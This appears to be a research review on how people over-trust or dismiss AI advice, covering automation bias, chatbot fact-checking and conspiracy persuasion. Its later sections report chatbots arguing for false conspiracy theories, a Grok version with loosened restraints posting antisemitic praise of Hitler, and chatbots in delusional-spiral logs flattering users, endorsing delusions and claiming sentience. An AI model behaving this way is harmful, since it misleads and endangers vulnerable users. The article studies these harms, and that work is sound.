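People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Those with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it did not noticeably reduce their confidence.

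Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often it happened, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents, then asked the chatbot and read "10 cents", counts as having followed it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, because the study randomized when the chatbot would be wrong. If wrong answers affected accuracy only when people consulted the chatbot, they lowered it by about 27 percentage points in those cases.

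The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. So they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of it. They still did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none, solving 46% of the puzzles when it was wrong and 64% when they worked alone. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, but money alone had only a small effect in the film experiments, which suggests that the feedback mattered.

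### Who resists?

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. In the first experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. People who did better on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, though, so relying on the chatbot may have raised the trust people reported, and catching it in a mistake may have lowered it.

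Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about attitudes a week before the task, though only 1,230 of the participants had answered those questions. They found that sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. Brief experience with the AI seemed to matter less than these existing attitudes. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, yet both groups judged the next seven in much the same way. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference.

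Sceptics also rejected more suggestions that were right. This did little harm in this job, because four of the last seven suggestions were wrong. Sceptics are better at checking a system that is often wrong, but they could easily do worse than more trusting people when it is usually right. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while a more trusting person catches 60% and rejects 10%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic judges 5.3 correctly on average and the trusting person 5.1. If only 5 suggestions in 100 were wrong, the sceptic would judge about 71 of the 100 correctly and the trusting person about 89.

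Attitudes also can't replace knowledge of the subject. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a figure, which anyone could find by checking the table, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions to recognize.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) proposed that background knowledge of AI affects how people use its advice on national security. The study tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended towards automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

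This seems at odds with the finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but the two teams measured different things. Someone may be keen to use AI without accepting its advice on whether an aircraft is hostile. Neither result shows that teaching people about AI would change how they respond to it, since people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways.

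### Ignoring good advice

People also reject much of the good advice AI gives them. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer only about a third of the time. Doctors seem to do something similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 and their usual reference materials, and others only the reference materials. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases. Among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

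The physicians got almost nothing out of a model that outperformed them. They may have seen good suggestions and kept to their own diagnoses, or they may have prompted the model in ways that produced worse suggestions than it gave on its own.

The same rule could lead people to rely on a machine too much or too little. Under Bayes' rule, a person who disagrees with a machine on a yes-or-no question should side with whichever is more likely to be right, if their mistakes are independent. People have to judge this from their confidence in their own answer and their opinion of the machine, either of which can be mistaken.

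A doctor who feels 85% sure of diagnoses that are right 65% of the time, and who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time, will overrule the AI whenever they disagree. In 100 cases they will disagree about 41 times, and the AI will be right in 28 of them. A film-goer who is 30% sure of a detail and thinks a chatbot is right 75% of the time will follow the chatbot, even if it is nearly always wrong about such details. Both go with whichever source they think is more likely to be right, but the doctor overestimates their own accuracy and the film-goer overestimates the chatbot's.

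Several results fit this account. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students gave in to a persistently wrong assistant more often on a question they were unsure about than on one they had been confident about. Kovach and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first estimates gave the AI less weight. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues discounted advice from both humans and algorithms. It may also matter whether people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. People in the pooled datasets did, while those in the film experiments did not have to.

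The account explains the flight simulator results less well. Those students knew that the gauges were always right and could have looked at them, so they didn't need confidence in their own judgement. Saved effort or inattention is a better explanation.

### Does deferring pay?

An experiment with an AI that is always wrong can measure how readily people defer to it, but it can't show whether deferring is a bad habit, because that depends on how often the AI is right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" just as rarely when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that might not be a problem, since they would mostly be replacing "I don't know" with correct answers.

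Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough calculation, because their chatbot was right about half the time. The last column below combines the puzzles it got right with those it got wrong.

| Experiment | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% |
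| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised people's average score in four of the five conditions. It didn't help people who were trying hard and learning from feedback, because they could do better alone. In the second and third experiments, the middle column is based on one puzzle per person, so those differences are uncertain.

For the first experiment, we can also work out how often the chatbot would have to be right for access to it to break even. If q is the share of puzzles on which it is right, and people follow it as readily whatever q is, then:

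71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

This gives a q of about 0.36. Access to any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised the average score. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

An average score gives every error the same weight, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. If the events that the flight simulator's aid missed had been engine fires, and the others routine radio calls, the students would have been safer without the aid, even though they scored higher with it.

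## Do people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them?

In most experiments on over-reliance, people had no reason to prefer one answer to another. Few people, for example, care what colour the team wore in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People may prefer one answer when an AI judges someone's competence, a political claim or a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. They might then follow the AI's advice mainly when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes, which is called selective adherence, and look for faults in it when it doesn't. If the people who check an AI do this, they will tend to miss the errors they would have made themselves.

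### Which teacher should go?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for both automation bias and selective adherence. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board, as parents and other volunteers there sometimes do. The board had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

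The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of the others had a bad one. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score over the written evaluations.

In the first study, with 605 people, 11.5% did this when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was significant, so the studies found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the consultants.

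This result looks very different from the one in the flight simulator, where students often followed an automated aid even when their gauges contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation are used to reliable automation, while their participants had little experience of algorithms in government. Checking was also much easier for the school board, because the contradictory evidence was in the same table as the score, while the students had to check their gauges as they flew.

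The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers analysed the choices of 792 participants of Dutch descent. When the teacher had the Moroccan surname, 12.3% followed the low score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had the Dutch surname.

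This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so they planned a one-sided test, and the difference was significant in that test (p = 0.042). It was not significant in an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The table below includes a third study, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran a year later with civil servants.

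| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Second study, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Third study, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Third study, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that an algorithm would make selective adherence worse, because its apparent neutrality would give people an excuse to act on their prejudices. Instead, the surname made a difference of one percentage point with the algorithm and almost seven with the consultants. The gap between those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.147), and the researchers conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. But the results are also consistent with the surname having no effect on how people used the algorithm's score.

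Evidence from real courts more clearly suggests selective adherence to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges had to consider an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to overrule similar scores for black defendants. The study was observational, however, so the judges may have had other information that explains part of the difference.

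### The childcare benefits scandal

While Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing their third study, a scandal much like their scenario brought down the Dutch government in mid-January 2021. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that seemed at high risk of fraud, and one of its criteria was nationality. Officials checked those claims by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt. A parliamentary report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, had appeared in December 2020.

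The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so human checks failed to correct the algorithm's bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, and it may be one. To confirm that, we would need to know whether officials were quicker to dismiss the algorithm's flags on families without a migration background.

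The third study took place in February 2021, with 1,345 civil servants. 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6% who followed the consultants' score. The effect of the surname also reversed. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.3% of the time when she had a Dutch one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the idea that the scandal made people warier of algorithms, though with so few people, the study could have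 missed a real difference. In the experiments on algorithmic transference, news of one algorithm's failure similarly made people expect others to fail.

The reversed effect of the surname is harder to explain. The civil servants may have learned from the scandal or wanted to seem unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with government links. They favoured the teacher with the Moroccan surname by about the same amount whether the score came from an algorithm (3.2 points) or from consultants (3.6), so they weren't reacting to algorithms in particular. They were also older and better educated than the people in the second study, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training explains the result, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials.

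The second study's result may also have been a fluke, and there was no selective adherence to remove. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a similar survey of civil servants from before the scandal.

### Verdicts that suit one side

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) measured participants' political views directly, whereas the Dutch studies didn't measure what individual participants thought of Moroccan-Dutch people. Liu and Moore ran three experiments with 804 people in total and registered their predictions in advance.

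Participants read about a reliable AI that had detected an unusual pattern in a person's decisions. In one story, which suited liberal views, a loan manager had rejected an unusual number of mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, which suited conservative views, a judge had ruled unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants said whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair. They also answered a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI.

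In the first experiment, people who were one standard deviation more conservative were 0.16 standard deviations less willing to act on verdicts that suited liberals and 0.15 more willing to act on verdicts that suited conservatives. Liu and Moore use the gap between the two, 0.31, to measure how much agreement mattered after allowing for general attitudes to AI. The table compares this gap with the effect of being one standard deviation more positive about AI's benefits. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

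| Experiment | Agreement: willingness to act | Agreement: trust | Liking AI: willingness to act | Liking AI: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (201 people) | 0.31 | 0.13* | 0.08* | 0.16 |
| Second (301) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.10* | 0.06* |
| Third (302), LGBTQ+ rights | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04* | 0.26 |
| Third, environment | 0.29 | 0.04* | 0.05* | 0.23 |

In the third experiment, Liu and Moore used people's views on the specific issue instead of their general politics, and asked whether the accused person should be suspended during an investigation. Across the experiments, agreeing with the verdict predicted people's willingness to act on it more consistently than liking AI did. But trust in the third experiment depended more on what people thought of AI in general. A person may therefore trust an AI and still not want to act on a verdict that clashes with their politics.

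These effects are modest. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. In the same experiment, a person with average politics for the sample was 0.59 standard deviations more willing to act on verdicts that suited liberals. This larger difference had little to do with whether participants were liberal or conservative.

Liu and Moore point out that their participants leaned left, but their estimates imply that even someone in the middle of the political scale would have been about 0.4 standard deviations more willing, and that only people close to 6 on the seven-point scale would have treated both kinds of verdict alike. Many people may think that discriminating against same-sex couples is worse than ruling against polluters too often.

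Participants never learned whether the AI's verdicts were right. Liu and Moore acknowledge that favouring a source that agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias, and the Bayesian model of the chatbot and the factory fire implies the same.

### Second opinions on a diagnosis

People also favour an AI that agrees with them on non-political questions. In a 2024 experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan, mental health professionals and students read about a patient and made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. They trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis.

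This kind of agreement is sometimes harmful. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When an AI's advice repeated a pathologist's mistake, the pathologist became more attached to the mistake, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. Surprisingly, the effect was weaker under time pressure. As in the factory-fire example, the usual measures of over-reliance would miss this harm.

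Rosbach also worked on *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice assistants that summarises the two experiments above. In it, 81 people each read descriptions of eight patients, chose one of three diagnoses for each patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then confirmed or contradicted their choice, and they answered again. The researchers wrote a plausible explanation for every diagnosis, so the AI could support any of them.

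People changed 45.7% of their diagnoses when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Their average confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed but fell by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this asymmetry as evidence of confirmation bias, since people seemed to give more weight to advice that supported them.

However, the small average fall combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. An unbiased person might also become more confident after switching. Suppose you give your first diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, and you think the AI is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other options. If the AI agrees with you, your confidence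 should rise to 92%, and if it contradicts you, you should switch to its diagnosis with 67% confidence.

The people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed may still have been biased, because disagreement lowered their confidence much less than agreement raised confidence. But they were probably the people who trusted the AI least or had been surest of their diagnosis, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The study shows more clearly that people still listened to the AI when it disagreed with them. The participants, who had no medical stake in the answer and little reason to be attached to it, gave up their own view almost half the time.

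### Chatbots as political referees

Political beliefs are usually harder to give up, and millions of people can now publicly ask a chatbot to settle a political argument. Users of the social network X can ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a post is true. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a similar service there. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025.

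People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. But both chatbots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. When both judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

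Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when people knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. In a summary of the results, Rand adds that trust in Grok is sharply divided by party.

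These people were judging Grok by its reputation, a prior belief that may have little to do with its answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 language models. The 30 questions covered topics such as the death penalty and school vouchers. Among the eight companies tested, people rated the models from xAI, which makes Grok, as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people in a later assessment rated Grok the most left-wing of all. Yet the people who turn to Grok for fact-checks are mostly Republicans.

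The same study suggests that people can notice bias in their own favour. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, though they should have thought left-leaning answers neutral if they judged a chatbot only by whether it agreed with them. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight and thought it was stronger, so people's politics still influenced their ratings. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

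Harrison notes that an answer people rate as neutral may still be factually wrong. Most of the questions were also about values, where no answer is simply correct. The results might differ for a factual question, such as whether an election was stolen.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

Perhaps the strongest evidence that people listen to an AI that disagrees with them comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed that believers had never heard good enough evidence about their particular theory. Psychologists have often supposed instead that evidence can't change such beliefs because they satisfy a psychological need.

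In two experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against each person's own version of the theory. Other participants talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs. According to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), it also worked on people who strongly distrusted AI.

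Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal later issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. Phelan explains in a notice from the journal's publisher that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected files in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the results above are essentially unchanged.

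Later experiments suggest that the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories mainly through the evidence it gave. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and most versions reduced belief. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* cites a follow-up in which people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People don't always know what changed their minds, but the ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, also attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies.

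This may explain why distrust of AI was no barrier. The former worker who suspected censorship could dismiss a chatbot that only repeated the official death toll, but would find it harder to dismiss one that explained how to look up the burial records, because the records wouldn't depend on the chatbot's honesty.

### Arguing people into one

These experiments can't distinguish believers who are persuaded by good evidence from those who are persuaded by anything that sounds like evidence. To tell them apart, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about. An AI fact-checker with internet access rated over 90% of the theories false.

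The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, average belief before the conversation was 55.

| Chatbot | Change after it argued against the theory | Change after it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard version | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

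Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The chatbot then corrected its false claims in a second conversation with the people it had misled, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

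Telling the chatbot to use accurate arguments reduced the harm by about two thirds. GPT-5.2, a more recent model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

In the first experiment, people had chosen theories they found at least partly credible, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was, to some extent, agreeing with them. They rated its arguments as slightly stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory (4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84), although 26.5% of its checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the other chatbot's. Trust in AI rose whichever side the chatbot took, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it argued for the theory and by 0.37 points after it argued against it.

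### Is it different when the adviser is human?

In most of these experiments, a machine's advice influenced people much as a person's did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in selective adherence between an algorithm's score and a consultant's. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used both a warm, hesitant, human-sounding voice and a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the human-sounding voice more trustworthy, but the choice of voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis or how confident they became.

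The most direct test is *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment in which 955 people talked to a language model about a belief such as a conspiracy theory. Some of them thought they were talking to a human expert. Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations weakened beliefs both in this group and among the other participants, with no significant difference between the two groups.

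In politics, an AI might have an advantage if people see it as neutral. In September 2025, Hegemann tested fact-checking labels on US Republicans, predicting that AI labels would reduce engagement with misleading posts less than community notes, which ordinary users write. But according to the LSE (2025), AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts. The case of Grok suggests that a chatbot can lose any such advantage once people associate it with one side.

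### When argument wins

An AI's agreement seems to matter most when people have little other information to judge it by. The school boards saw a number, Liu and Moore's participants read that an AI had found an anomaly, and the voice assistant gave two or three sentences. But in the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the chatbot made about 35 claims per conversation, a dozen of them specific and checkable. People who get an argument, rather than only a verdict, can judge the argument as well as the source, and may change their minds even if they don't trust the source.

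This comparison isn't proof, because it is between different experiments with different people. The subject may also matter, because evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false but can't by itself show how much a country should spend on defence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot. Different versions gave the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, people moved in the chatbot's direction. But about a third of the conservatives whose chatbot favoured cuts became more attached to their original position, as did over half of the liberals whose chatbot favoured increases. These shares are uncertain because the study was exploratory and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out.

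A larger experiment found neither persuasion nor this kind of backlash. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans choose a political issue and discuss it with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People felt warmer towards the opposing party after a chatbot from that party agreed with them, and cooler towards their own party after a chatbot from it disagreed. Their positions on the issue didn't measurably change in any group, and most of the effects that did appear were gone a month later.

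A long argument from a chatbot can leave political opinions unchanged, even though similar conversations changed beliefs about conspiracy theories. This may be because the conspiracy chatbots were told to persuade and had a factual claim to attack, while the partisan ones mainly expressed a point of view. To separate these explanations, researchers could give people who hold the same belief either an AI's verdict alone or its full argument, on both factual and moral questions.

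## When do people take an AI error for a hidden truth?

The former worker in the factory-fire example thought that a wrong death toll revealed what the inquiry had covered up. Researchers have rarely tested for this reaction directly. In the closest study, students received false statements about their own personalities, a subject they should know better than any machine.

### A false profile of yourself

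In *Navigating AI Fallibility*, Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024) told students that an AI called SAMI would read their self-introductions and match them with project teammates. In fact, the researchers wrote SAMI's statements about each student's personality, using a questionnaire the student had filled in earlier. Of the 20 students they interviewed, ten read statements that matched their answers and ten read statements that contradicted them. One student who thought himself meticulous, for example, read that he could be somewhat careless.

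Only two of the ten students with false profiles gave them the lowest accuracy rating. The other eight gave them a 2 or a 3 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat accurate".

The students made sense of SAMI in three ways, and often switched between them. Some thought it worked like a machine, and they blamed its mistakes on the input, such as a vague self-introduction. Some thought it reasoned like a human, and they forgave its mistakes because they saw it as a well-meaning helper. Others thought of it as a kind of magic that could find patterns no person could see. When students saw it this way, they tended to defer to SAMI and look for some truth in its false statements.

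The meticulous student rated his own technical skills as expert. He couldn't see where some of SAMI's claims came from, so he supposed that it had found a pattern in other information. He said that if a person had told him the same thing without any visible basis, he would have thought the person was wrong. Another student rated her profile as very inaccurate but was relieved to learn that it was fake. "Deep down I was like, 'ok, well, maybe it is right,'" she said. Someone who saw only her rating would have thought that she had dismissed the profile.

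These interviews can't show whether the magical view made students defer or whether students adopted it afterwards to explain their deference. A middling rating may also be reasonable, since even a meticulous person is careless sometimes.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment as a survey of 198 students. The 141 who got false profiles lost more trust in SAMI than those who got accurate ones, and came to think it less intelligent. So most people probably treated the errors as errors. But students who knew less about AI lost less trust after a false profile. People who know little about AI are also more likely to find it magical, so this is some evidence that people in awe of AI might lose less trust when it makes mistakes.

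### Horoscopes and flattering predictions

People accepted dubious descriptions of themselves long before AI. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and then handing each the same description, drawn largely from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

Wang and colleagues think the Forer effect helps explain their results, and they cite research showing that it is stronger when people see the assessor as an authority. But Forer's statements were vague enough to fit almost anyone. His students were mostly right that the description fitted them, but mistakenly thought it was about them in particular. SAMI's statements, which contradicted what students had said about themselves, got much lower ratings than Forer's.

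In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) compared AI with astrology by giving 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, their horoscope and a personality test. Half the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones.

People who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI. In Lee and colleagues' model, the person with the strongest paranormal beliefs in the sample would rate the AI's prediction about 1.6 points more valid, on a seven-point scale, than the person with the weakest. The predicted gap between those who liked AI most and least was about 1.4 points. More analytical thinking made no clear difference. Some of these links may exist only because some people rate everything highly.

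Participants also rated unfavourable predictions 1.2 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever the source. This could be motivated reasoning, but people who expected to invest well also had reason to doubt a prediction that they wouldn't.

### Grok's deleted posts

In July 2025, Grok, X's chatbot, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Its maker, xAI, removed the posts. The Forward's *Grok’s Nazi break with reality is fueling real-life delusions* reports that some users took the posts as a revelation. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, wrote that screenshots of the posts had spread "not because they were shocking, but because they were true". Another user wrote of "a crack in the matrix".

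Torba was already an open antisemite, so Grok's output matched his beliefs. But he and others also thought that AI finds real patterns in data, that companies stop it from reporting them, and that these restrictions had failed for a few hours.

xAI gave a different account when it apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to the code around the language model, which had been live for about 16 hours. The update included instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending the politically correct. According to xAI, this led Grok to repeat extremist views from the posts it was answering. Both accounts say that Grok had lost some restraint. In xAI's version, however, the unrestrained chatbot was echoing its users, who included antisemites, and had discovered nothing.

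Many users treated the deletion as proof that the posts were true. Suppose a company would delete such posts 95% of the time if they were embarrassing truths, and 95% of the time if they were hateful falsehoods. Under Bayes' rule, the deletion should then leave a reader's belief in the posts unchanged. Readers could not use it to tell the two explanations apart, and the same was true of the corrections from a chatbot that the former worker thought might be censored.

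### Why a chatbot's confession is a guess

When a user asked Grok what had happened, it replied that "Elon's tweaks dialed back the PC filters". To someone who already suspected censorship, this must have sounded like an insider admitting it.

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. It normally has no record of what engineers changed that week, unless someone includes this in the text it works from. It can still produce a plausible explanation from news reports, other people's posts and the wording of the question. Grok had plenty of such material to draw on. The Forward notes that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had spent weeks talking about the coming update and had publicly complained about Grok's sources.

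Grok's explanation was partly right, since the instructions xAI blamed did loosen Grok's restraint, but a correct guess doesn't require inside knowledge. The wording of a question can also shape the reply. A user who asks a chatbot what its makers won't let it say has already assumed that they are hiding something, and the chatbot is likely to produce a reply that fits that assumption.

A chatbot's confession is weaker evidence than the same words from a person, who usually has something to lose by confessing. Users can test the chatbot's confession by starting a new conversation and asking a question that assumes the opposite. If the chatbot then gives the opposite account, neither account is strong evidence.

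### Nineteen people who lost touch with reality

Some people come to believe in a hidden truth over months of conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to themselves or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

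In some cases, the delusion began with a chatbot's error. One user relied on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

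Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things that users and chatbots said, had a language model apply them to every message, and checked a sample by hand. The table shows some of the main results, averaged across participants. The last column shows how often most human raters agreed with the language model when it applied the code.

| Code | Share of the speaker's messages | Human raters agreed |
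|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot claims grand significance for the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The samples were small, and the figure for grand significance is probably much too high. There is better evidence that chatbots claimed to be sentient, which they did in 18 of the 19 logs.

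For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started by using the chatbot for practical tasks. Later, some saw it as an "intellectual authority" or thought it was alive, and some acted on their beliefs, for instance by applying for patents.

### Who was leading whom?

A chatbot might only repeat a delusion that the user would have developed anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in the order of messages in chat logs collected from 19 users in the same project. In their model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, for both the user and the chatbot. This effect fades with time, but the effects of messages in quick succession add up.

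The model fitted the logs much better when it included chatbots' influence on users. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and faded more slowly. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall. Its earlier messages raised the log-odds that its next one would be delusional by an average of 1.09, roughly tripling the odds. The average for each of the other three effects was below 0.4.

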